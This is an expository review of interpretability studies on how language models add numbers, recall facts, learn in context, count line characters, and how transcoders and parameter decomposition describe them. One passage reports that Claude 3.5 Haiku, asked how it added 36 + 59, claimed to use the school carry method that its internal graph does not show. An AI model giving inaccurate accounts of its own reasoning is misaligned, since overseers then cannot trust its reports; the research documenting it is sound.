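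Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that all three use an algorithm to add. They ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and found that the residual stream after the first layer varies in regular cycles, most clearly of length 2, 5 and 10. They therefore describe a number a as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles, using nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

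To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum a′ + b and replaced the stream at a′ with the helix formula's vector for a different number, a. If the model uses the helix, the logit of a + b should rise. It rose by 7.21 with the helix vector and by 8.34 with the model's true vector for a. It rose by 6.13 with a statistical summary that had the same number of dimensions, and by 3.09 with a polynomial. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on three other tasks, including integer division, so it may not capture everything the model stores about numbers.

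In their account, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 read off the answer. The steps resemble the method that toy networks learn for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the circle of length 10 works like a dial with ten marks, which starts at 6, moves nine marks forward, and stops at 5. The four circles alone can't distinguish 95 from 195, because all four lengths divide 100, so the model must also use the straight-line part of the helix or some other cue.

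Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model does the turning step with an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate any part that computes it. Their evidence that models represent numbers and sums on a helix is therefore stronger than their evidence about how a model gets from one to the other. They also say that a model may combine this method with others, and the sum's helix had less effect in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models. There is some reason for this caution, since Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the training set-up can lead a toy network to a different algorithm for modular addition, or to several in parallel.

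Many of the neurons would fit either the helix or the heuristic description. If a neuron's activity follows a wave of length 10 in a + b, it peaks on all sums with a particular last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit pattern. A wave of length 2 gives an odd-or-even rule, and a wave of length 100 gives a range. But a neuron for multiples of 8 fits none of the helix's four wavelengths. Counting how many important neurons respond to remainders after division by numbers such as 3, 7 or 8 would help to show how much of the computation the helix leaves out.

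### Rough size and last digit

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly determine properties such as whether it is odd. Anthropic researchers found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which trace a single prompt through a substitute model built from learned features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes its results for 36 + 59.

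One path estimates the rough size of the sum: features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit: a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate is off by 3, but any error below 5 would have given the same answer.

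The five rules in the worked example can also be grouped this way. "Odd" and "multiple of 5" together mean the number ends in 5, and the two ranges give its rough size. Neither path needs to carry a 1. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had used the school method, including the carry, which doesn't appear in the graph.

Arora and colleagues found the part of addition that handles the last digit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without using learned features. Some individual neurons track the last digit of the sum, and others track whether the sum is odd or even.

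Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successful cases. They also grouped features by hand into the paths they describe, and each feature may leave out some of what the underlying neurons do.

### Digit by digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* for a more orderly procedure, with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. They gave Llama 3 8B and other models sums of three-digit numbers and scored each MLP neuron by how well its activity distinguishes the digit pairs in one column, such as 7 + 1 from 4 + 3. Neurons above a threshold formed the circuit for that column, and the three circuits were largely distinct.

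Researchers tested the circuits by running a sum such as 347 + 231 = 578 while replacing the activity of the neurons for the units digit with their activity on 261 + 512 = 773. If the model computes each digit separately, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended change in 51 per cent of additions for the units digit, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent.

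The swaps were more precise than these rates suggest, because digits in other columns seldom changed along with the intended one, but they also introduced some wrong digits. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units neurons lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 points, and other combinations of the two sums' digits gained 18. The remaining 30 or so went to answers with at least one digit that matches neither sum in its column.

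A separate experiment swapped in a column that should produce a carry. The researchers again started from 347 + 231, but took the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The model's answer shifted mostly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. Baeumel and colleagues infer that another mechanism handles carries. The result also fits the two-path account, in which the swap would leave the rough-size path, and therefore the tens digit, unchanged.

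They suggest that the heuristics are fragments of these circuits. A neuron for even results would belong to the units circuit, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 to the hundreds circuit. They inspected the 20 highest-scoring neurons per circuit in each of ten layers and found such neurons where they expected them, though they describe this check as small and preliminary. They had also already selected these neurons for responding to a single column, so the check was unlikely to find rules that depend on several columns, such as remainders after division by 3 or 7.

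### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

If a model has one mechanism for addition, it should use that mechanism whether the sum appears in symbols, in a word problem or in Python code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, ranked neurons separately for the three formats in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. The lists overlapped most at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists had proportionally less in common, so the neurons that the formats share are those with the largest effects.

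For addition and subtraction, the neurons common to all three lists recovered nearly all of the model's performance when each list had between about 100 and 500 neurons per layer. As before, attention and the earlier layers ran as usual. Performance on multiplication and division improved more gradually as the lists grew. Silencing the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while silencing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

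The researchers also collected problems that the model solves in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. They conclude that the formats use one circuit in different states of activity. But these neurons lie in the layers where the answer forms, so their activity on the successful run probably already encodes the right answer. Copying it would then correct the output even if the error came earlier, such as from misreading a word problem. The experiment shows that the formats share the last stage of the computation, but it is weaker evidence that they share the earlier stages.

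Neurons in the shared group kept similar, though not identical, roles across formats. Using the classification by Nikankin and colleagues, Naganna and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the shared addition neurons matched exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats. The average over the four operations was 31 per cent. For addition in symbols, about 79 per cent of the labels described the result, and most of the rest described the input numbers. This roughly fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's proposal that the later layers mostly read off a sum that has already formed, but neurons that each compute one property of the result would receive the same labels.

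### Few neurons, many neurons and general rules

Whether a model uses heuristics or an algorithm is a different question from whether it uses few neurons or many. The worked example is a bag of heuristics with only five parts. The toy networks that add modulo 113 run an exact algorithm, but each of their neurons can contribute to every answer.

The four studies that count neurons give very different figures, mainly because they select neurons in different ways.

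| Study | Model | Neurons | How researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | About 1.5% of each later layer, per operation | Effect of patching each neuron |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 1% of all neurons (4,587) | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Naganna and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Those common to lists of about 100–500 per layer | Effect of patching each neuron |
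| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 60.3% of each layer searched | Activity that varies with a column's digits |

The 60 per cent figure shows how widely information about the digits spreads, but a neuron's activity can vary with a digit without much affecting the answer. The other three figures measure effects on the answer, and they suggest that a small share of neurons is responsible for most of them, though the number of neurons is still large. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 neurons in GPT-J and set the rest to their average values, the model completed only 80 per cent of the prompts.

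The general method of adding by turning a dial is simple, but the description of how those neurons carry it out in GPT-J is long and still incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each neuron with waves in a, b and a + b, which takes 27 fitted numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 for the whole set. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved roughly 75 per cent of the neurons' performance.

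How general a model's method is depends on which sums it gets right. A bag of heuristics can amount to an algorithm if its rules never fail. In the worked example, only one number in every 30 satisfies all three remainder rules, so the rules combined with any estimate off by less than 15 always identify the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues argue that Llama 3 8B has no robust algorithm, because its rules sometimes fail. On their prompts, it gets 97 per cent of additions right but only 84 per cent of multiplications. GPT-J gets 23 per cent of their additions right, with numbers up to 300. It gets 80.5 per cent right on the sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark used, which had numbers up to 99 and some added instructions. The prompts differ, so larger numbers may not explain the whole gap.

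Lindsey and colleagues found better evidence of generality in the range of texts that activate one feature. Their feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also responds in tables of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes must end at minute 45. It also responds in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* first appeared in 1960, and its volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised table of single-digit sums can thus serve very different tasks, much as people use memorised tables in column addition.

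The arithmetic experiments on language models described here all stop at three-digit numbers, and most use models that produce the answer as one token. Longer numbers would better distinguish algorithms from heuristics, because a heuristic for results between 150 and 180 would not apply to them, while a column-by-column algorithm still could.

### Facts as sums of partial answers

Factual recall differs from arithmetic because no algorithm can work out an athlete's sport from his name, so the network has to store the pair. In December 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer this kind of lookup neuron by neuron in Pythia 2.8B. They traced it to a few early MLP layers but couldn't explain how the neurons there turn a name into a sport. They suspected there might be little to explain beyond the stored table, since unrelated facts share no intermediate steps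 that neurons could reuse.

A complete description of such a table must therefore be long, even if each fact uses only a few neurons. The model could store the table using computation in superposition, which would also explain why studying neurons one at a time gave no clear answer, but Nanda and colleagues didn't establish that the model works this way.

In 2024, Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda studied how a model retrieves a stored fact for prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found several separate mechanisms whose contributions add up, a pattern they called the additive motif. Some attention heads read "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read "country" and raise the scores of many country names. The model answers "Italy" because both groups raise its score, just as 95 is chosen because it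 fits the rules for both size and remainder. Some heads do both, and their output is the sum of separate contributions from different words in the prompt.

An additive mechanism isn't necessarily dense. The contributions in the Colosseum example fall into a handful of types, and a researcher can name what each type favours. But no single type is enough to produce the answer, so looking for the answer in one place would miss most of the mechanism.

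Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku as well. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and it also has a shortcut that doesn't depend on Texas. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals.

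## In-context learning carried by groups of attention heads

The parts behind in-context learning are as weak as those behind arithmetic, but researchers can explain more fully how they combine. A language model learns in context when it picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a prompt might list complaints about meals, each followed by "bar", and descriptions of pleasant evenings, each followed by "foo". The model will label a new complaint "bar", although nothing in its training linked that word to complaints.

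In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024), Hakaze Cho and colleagues described how the model encodes each sentence, merges it with its label, and then looks up the examples that resemble the new sentence. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out which attention heads do what in Qwen3 4B, SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The figures below are for Qwen, which has 1,152 heads, unless another model is named.

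### A memory inside the prompt

Gao and Gao score an answer by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. With twelve examples, Qwen's average margin was 0.68 nats, which makes the right label about twice as likely as the wrong one. Most of their experiments patch activity between two prompts that match token for token except in one place.

At the current position, an attention head forms a query, compares it with a key at every earlier position, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. It then copies a weighted mix of the values at those positions. In Gao and Gao's account, each label's position serves as one entry in a memory, with the label as its value and the class of the preceding sentence as its key.

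About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23, called writers, attend from each label back to its sentence and add the class to the residual stream at the label. Two experiments separate the roles of keys and values in the eight heads that read the stored classes most sharply. When Gao and Gao swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, the values these heads read moved the margin by −2.16 nats, and the keys moved it by 0.56 in the opposite direction. When they kept the labels but replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the keys moved the margin by −0.55 and the values by only 0.10. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed almost nothing.

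Two heads in layers 22 and 23 then classify the new sentence. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt whose last sentence belongs to the other class produced 40 per cent of the change in the answer caused by switching to that prompt. Replacing the outputs of random pairs of heads from the same layers produced less than 4 per cent.

About ninety heads in the upper layers, the readers, match the new sentence's class against the stored keys and copy the labels that fit. A reader's total attention to the matching labels should be

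m = n·e^L ÷ (n·e^L + (N − n) + c),

where N is the number of labels, n the number that match, L the extra score a match receives, and c the combined weight of all other positions. Much of c belongs to the first position in the prompt, the attention sink, where heads put attention they have no other use for. With illustrative values of N = 12, n = 6, L = 2 and c = 20, a reader puts 63 per cent of its attention on the matching labels.

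A signal that Gao and Gao call the gate controls c. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect whether any label has occurred twice, and later heads pool this information into one direction in the residual stream at the end of the prompt. If no label repeats, there is little evidence of a pattern to follow, and the readers attend mostly to the sink. Adding the gate direction to such prompts lowered the sink's score relative to a matching label's by up to 3.65 in the three readers that Gao and Gao examined most closely, a 38-fold change in the ratio of attention. In the illustration, multiplying c by 38 would cut attention to the matching labels from 63 per cent to about 5. When Gao and Gao removed the sixteen detecting heads, the signal fell only halfway towards its level in prompts without repeats, and they don't know where the other half comes from.

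Finally, 24 heads called brakes lower the score of whichever label came last in the prompt. They resemble the heads that lower the score of the right answer in the IOI task. The reader heads attend more to recent labels, and without the brakes the model tends to predict the last label regardless of the sentence's content.

### Weak alone, strong together

Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of attention heads with their average values, first one head at a time and then in groups. They picked the groups using one set of prompts and tested them on another.

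| Heads removed | Change in margin, Qwen3 4B | Change in margin, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| The one head whose loss lowers the margin most | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| The one head whose loss raises it most | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

Removing twenty readers lowers Qwen's margin by about its whole average value, which would leave the model close to guessing. In Llama, Gao and Gao tested each of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27, and 271 of them moved the margin by 0.03 or less. A search that tests heads one by one and discards the weak ones would have missed most of the 24 brakes, which together move the margin by 1.90.

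That total averages 0.08 per brake, more than nearly every head's effect on its own, so the joint effect is probably larger than the sum of the separate ones. Gao and Gao measured this directly for the heads they had not yet named in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen. With one type of label, the separate effects added up to −0.01 nats, but removing all those heads together worsened performance by 0.36 nats. Some heads whose removal helped when the rest were present stopped helping once the rest were gone, so a head's effect depends on which others are still active, as with self-repair.

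The number of heads varies by step. Two heads account for much of the new sentence's class, sixteen detect repeats, and dozens do the reading. Gao and Gao attribute the difference to how much output each step needs.

### What one head can write

No head in Qwen adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the margin, so it takes at least four heads to produce the model's margin of 0.68 nats through direct contributions alone. Switching the new sentence to the other class moves the margin from +0.68 to about −0.65, the change of 1.3 nats that Gao and Gao measured. This change also needs at least four heads, because one head can go from +0.2 to −0.2 and so supply 0.4 nats of it. A margin of 1.3 nats on a single prompt would need at least seven.

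In practice the model uses many more heads, with 14 supplying half of the change and 46 supplying 80 per cent. The limit also covers only what heads write directly to the logits, and the readers write little there. Most of the direct effect comes from the copiers, heads in the last six layers that use the information the readers have gathered. About a third of the readers' effect goes directly to the logits, and the rest passes through copiers and late MLP layers. The limit therefore explains why no single head can produce the answer, but not why there are ninety readers.

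Attention heads can write more than 0.2 nats. A small four-layer transformer that Gao and Gao trained on an artificial version of the task reached margins near 10 nats with one or two readers. Pretrained heads may also write more under other conditions. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel studied a different task, applying abstract rules to arbitrary tokens, and found that a head's causal contribution grew up to eightfold between one example and ten.

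Gao and Gao tested their explanation by increasing the output of a few readers. If the model needs many readers only because each one writes too little, a few with larger outputs should be able to replace the rest. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats for rare-word labels such as "zorp", compared with 0.04 for three random heads. But removing the other seventeen readers lowered it by 0.89, and quadrupling the output of the three recovered only about half of that loss. For labels like "foo", the loss was 0.50, and the three recovered almost none of it. Multiplying their output by eight gave worse results.

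Gao and Gao conclude that the seventeen carry information that the three lack, and they leave open why training spread the work this way. Their measurements suggest one possible reason, which is that combining several readers reduces noise. A single reader scores matching labels 0.2 to 0.4 nats above the others, but its scores also vary by about 0.5 from one label position to the next. Amplifying one reader multiplies both, so a fourfold increase turns a preference of 0.3 and a variation of 0.5 into 1.2 and 2.0. Four such readers with independent variations would add up to the same preference of 1.2 but a variation of only 1.0. Newgas's dense network gets the same advantage from averaging over many neurons. Gao and Gao didn't test this explanation, and it would contradict their claim that a lack of signal in single heads plays no part.

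### Keeping 79 heads, or 189

To test whether the named heads are enough, Gao and Gao kept them and replaced the output of every other head with its output on another prompt of the same kind. They did this only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. All heads ran normally at earlier positions, so the test covers how the model reads the memory but not how it builds it. The table gives the resulting margins in nats.

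| Heads kept at the final position | Labels like "zorp" | Labels like "foo" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| About 79 random heads from the same layers | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |

Gao and Gao report that the 79 heads retain a share of about 60 per cent, and these figures give 59 per cent for one kind of label and 49 per cent for the other. These shares are well below the usual threshold of 85 per cent, although the random heads retain little or nothing. The other 110 heads come from a second search, on prompts whose labels are meaningful words such as "animal" and "food".

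The larger set more than doubles the model's margin, which Gao and Gao take as a sign that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. But by Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test, which also counts overshooting as an error, the larger set fits worse than the smaller one, with gaps of 1.26 and 0.89 nats compared with 0.47 and 0.28. It overshoots because the omitted late heads mostly push against the answer. These heads are weak and unnamed, but they help set the model's confidence.

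The 189 heads do better on the word labels for which the researchers found the extra 110. Gao and Gao ran each of these prompts with the natural labels and again with the labels swapped, to separate the effect of the examples from that of the words' meanings. The examples' effect was 2.87 nats, and the 189 heads reproduced it to within 0.16 nats. A random set of 189 heads reproduced none of it.

These results depend heavily on what replaces the omitted heads. When Gao and Gao used each head's average over ordinary text, the margin fell to between −0.8 and −0.9 nats whether they kept the named heads, random heads or no heads, so the test didn't distinguish good circuits from bad ones. They believe that replacing about a thousand outputs this way gave the late layers input unlike any they normally receive. Their first attempt with matched prompts was also flawed. They took the replacement values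 from the same sentences with a different pair of labels, but those prompts have the same answer pattern, which helped the circuit. The 79 heads therefore seemed to beat the full model by 0.49 nats on labels like "foo", but after the correction they fell short of it by 0.28 nats.

### Directions in place of a minimal list

The groups fit poorly with minimality, because removing any one reader or brake from the intact model reduces its performance very little. Gao and Gao didn't run the original, looser minimality test, which also counts a head that matters only after others are removed, so they have not shown that their circuit fails it.

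Gao and Gao describe a group of attention heads by the direction it reads or writes in the residual stream, and compare that direction with random ones. None of the heads that write the class carries more than 5 per cent of the effect, and removing six of them does no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers. But for each task they all write the class along a single direction. Gao and Gao tested this direction on a rule that the model cannot learn from examples, one based on the parity of a word. When they added the direction at the labels and at the end of the prompt, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent, while random directions had almost no effect.

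Treating a group of heads as one part gives a much shorter description than listing the heads, just as a hundred neurons that write the same vector can be counted as one part. The group description is also more stable. Gao and Gao found that many heads barely matter when the labels are arbitrary but contribute when the labels are words, so a minimal list of heads made for one kind of label would be wrong for the other.

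A direction can still account for only part of a mechanism. When Gao and Gao removed the gate direction from the inputs that determine where twenty readers attend, they cancelled only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer. Removing it from the attention inputs of every head from layer 23 on cancelled no more. They couldn't tell whether the rest travels through the same readers in a form that this removal misses, or through many other heads that each respond weakly. The formula for the readers' attention is also incomplete. When fitted on prompts with twelve examples and applied to prompts with eighteen, it overestimated attention to matching labels in over 90 per cent of heads.

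### Beyond two labels and three models

Gao and Gao's account covers short sentences sorted into two classes, with at most twelve examples. They didn't test instructions, long texts or choices among many classes. Other tasks may need different connections. In Gemma 2 2B, *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that a simple circuit that gathers information from the examples is largely sufficient for some tasks, while others also need paths that carry information from one example to the next.

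The main parts recurred in all three models that Gao and Gao studied, and in versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but the connections varied. In Qwen, twenty readers carried about 60 per cent of the effect of changing an example's class. The readers carried all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels weakened the gate signal in all three models, but changed the answer as predicted only in Qwen. Gao and Gao ran all of these tests, and no outside group appears to have repeated them yet.

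### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a different way that attention heads share work in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When text is wrapped to a fixed width, the model must predict a line break if the next word won't fit. In one prompt the lines hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten with its space and full stop. The model correctly starts a new line. It receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to keep its own count of characters.

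Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores this count as a position along a curve in the residual stream. The curve twists through about six dimensions, which contain 95 per cent of the variation in the average activity for counts from 1 to 150. If the counts lay along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart, or the vectors for large counts would have to be very long.

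The output of a single first-layer head varies almost entirely along one line, so it takes several heads to produce the curve. Each attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent ones. If a head switches after four tokens and looks back over eight, and a token averages four characters, its output first corresponds to a character count of about 16 and later to one of at least 48. The head adjusts these estimates when the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short. Other heads switch at other distances, and the sum of all the heads' outputs follows the curve. The five main heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

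Later heads compare the character count with the line width. Three heads in one layer respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line. The first gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the outputs of the other two change over the ranges where the first head's output is ambiguous, so the sum of all three outputs identifies the distance.

Both studies attribute the division of work to limits on what one head can write, but the heads divide it differently. In Qwen, the heads that read the labels do largely the same job, and their contributions add up to a stronger answer. Haiku's counting heads each supply a different part of the curve, so losing one should blur the count over a particular range. No single head holds the count, but it takes only eleven heads, while reading the labels takes dozens of weak contributors.

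Gurnee and colleagues also compared two descriptions of the same mechanism. Sparse features divide the character count into ten overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the researchers needed these features to find the mechanism after early attempts without them failed. But listing the features and their interactions takes longer than describing one curve and how attention heads rotate it, a difference they call a "complexity tax". They offer the case as an existence proof rather than a general method. Their approach worked because they could name the quantity involved and vary it, which is much harder for most of what a language model represents.

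To check that the model uses the curve, they replaced the activity in the curve's six dimensions with the average for another count, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing those dimensions harmed predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens. These tests show that the stored count affects the model's predictions, but the tests intervened on the curve rather than on the heads that build it. The evidence that the heads divide this work comes from their weights, attention patterns and outputs.

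T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) partly reproduces this result outside Anthropic. It reports similar curves in several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, while GPT-2 represents the count poorly and seldom breaks lines correctly. The count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, depending on the model, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found it in Haiku's first two layers. T-Tech looked only at what the models' activity contains and didn't test which heads produce it.

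## Splitting a dense model into sparsely used parts

In Qwen and Haiku, researchers replaced a long list of attention heads with the one direction or curve that the heads write together, which was possible because they already knew roughly what the heads were computing. Others try to find such units automatically, expecting a dense model to look sparse once the right units are found. They either replace the model's layers with wider networks that use few units at a time, or keep the model's own weights and rewrite them as a sum of simple pieces.

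### Transcoders and error nodes

A transcoder is a wide network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's hidden units are learned features, and only a few are active at each token. Each feature reads from the residual stream along one direction, its encoder vector, and writes to it along another, its decoder vector. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature also writes to later layers.

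To build a replacement model, researchers swap each MLP layer for a transcoder and leave the attention heads unchanged. This model only approximates the original, so to study a single prompt they add error terms, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Each error term is the MLP layer's true output minus the transcoder's. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt, because the errors differ between inputs.

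The researchers then freeze the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear steps at their values for the prompt. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), this makes the model linear around that input, so each node's input is a plain sum. One feature's direct contribution to a later one is

activation of the source × (decoder vector of the source · encoder vector of the target)

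plus similar terms for routes through the frozen attention heads. If the source has an activation of 3 and the two vectors have a dot product of 0.5, the source adds 1.5 to the target's input.

The resulting attribution graph has four kinds of node: token vectors, active features, error terms and output logits. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The graph can therefore show that a prediction depended on activity the transcoders missed, but not where that activity came from. It also doesn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another, because the attention patterns are frozen.

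These graphs are too large to read in full. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential features and then prunes the weakest nodes and edges. In the study of vision-language models, researchers dropped every edge below a threshold, and human experts derived the final circuit from what was left. How sparse the final graph looks therefore depends on the chosen cut-offs.

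### How well the replacement imitates the model

Error terms guarantee that a replacement model matches the original exactly, so a fair test has to omit them. The best replacement by Ameisen and colleagues (2025) for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on about half of their test prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell. In ten sample images, the replacement kept the composition, object placement and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

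In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested transcoders more severely on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model's prediction loss is 2.71 nats, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 6.6 per cent. They replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output. In one version each transcoder received activity from the original model, and in the other it received activity that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders.

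When tested on the kind of input they were trained on, the best transcoders added 0.18 nats to the loss for clean inputs and 0.32 for inputs containing errors. When the researchers swapped the inputs, the transcoders trained on clean inputs added 2.9 to 3.5 nats, and those trained on inputs with errors added 1.6 to 2.2. An extra 2.9 nats cuts the typical probability of the right token to under 0.4 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on inputs with errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. A replacement can thus come close to a model's output by a different computation, and a sparse graph of the replacement may then describe that computation instead of the original model's.

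The size of the transcoder also affects which features it finds. Bushnaq and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, matching features that write in similar directions. Of the active features in the smaller transcoder, 57 per cent had more than one match in the larger one. The larger transcoder had partly split the smaller one's features into narrower ones, which is a step towards a useless dictionary with one entry per data point.

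### Writing the weights as a sum of pieces

Parameter decomposition works on the original weights. It has four steps:

1. Write every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece reads its input x along one direction, V, and writes along another, U, so its output is U × (V·x). On inputs with nothing along V, it does nothing. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can overlap as features in superposition do. A remainder holds whatever the pieces miss, so that the total always equals the original weights.
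2. Give each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a piece is unimportant on an input to the extent that researchers can ablate it by any amount without changing the output. A second neural network learns to predict g from the model's internal activity.
3. Multiply each piece by g + (1 − g) × r, where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and one with importance 0.25 stays between 0.25 and 1.
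4. Train the pieces and the importance network together, so that the output stays close to the original model's for every choice of r while the importances stay as low as possible.

The third step is a much stricter test than switching off all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose someone invents a separate set of weights for each training text, chosen only because it gives the right output there, and labels it the only important piece on that text. With every other piece off, this decomposition reproduces the model's outputs perfectly but doesn't describe the model. When the ablation leaves some of the other pieces partly on, the output becomes badly wrong. The stricter test also catches parts that cancel each other, since removing just one of them changes the output.

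The remainder always has importance 0, so the model must work with or without it. An extra penalty discourages a piece from serving two unrelated functions. This penalty is larger for one piece that matters half the time than the total for two pieces that each matter a quarter of the time.

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole model, so it required too much computation for anything but toy networks. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025 and used rank-one pieces, the learned importance network and random values of r. Its developers tested it mainly on toy models with known mechanisms, and other researchers applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

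### From random to adversarial ablation

Random ablations can miss the combinations that do the most damage. Suppose 10,000 unimportant pieces each change a logit by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards, so their effects cancel. Setting each to a random strength typically moves the logit by about 0.3, but keeping all the positive pieces and deleting all the negative ones moves it by 50.

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because APD was taken), published in May 2026, searches for such combinations during training. An optimisation procedure, the adversary, repeatedly adjusts r to push the masked model's output as far as possible from the original's, and training then works to reduce that difference. Training also still uses random ablations, which keep it from stalling early or concentrating only on worst cases.

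Yet an adversary free to choose r separately for every token would reject decompositions that are intuitively right. In a network with circuits in superposition, the noise from idle circuits is harmless because it mostly cancels, but this adversary can keep the noise of one sign and delete the rest, as in the example. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate their decomposition with a single set of ablations shared across 128 text sequences, so the adversary has to find faults that recur.

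### 205 pieces per token

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers of their four-layer model, which together have about 28 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 pieces are important at each token, which is about 2 per cent of those in use, or about 8.5 per matrix. Counting both vectors of each piece, 205 pieces contain between 300,000 and 800,000 numbers.

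The table shows how much worse the model performs when described this way. The last column gives the point in the original model's training when it had the same loss.

| Pieces left running | Loss in nats | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces kept, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
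| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

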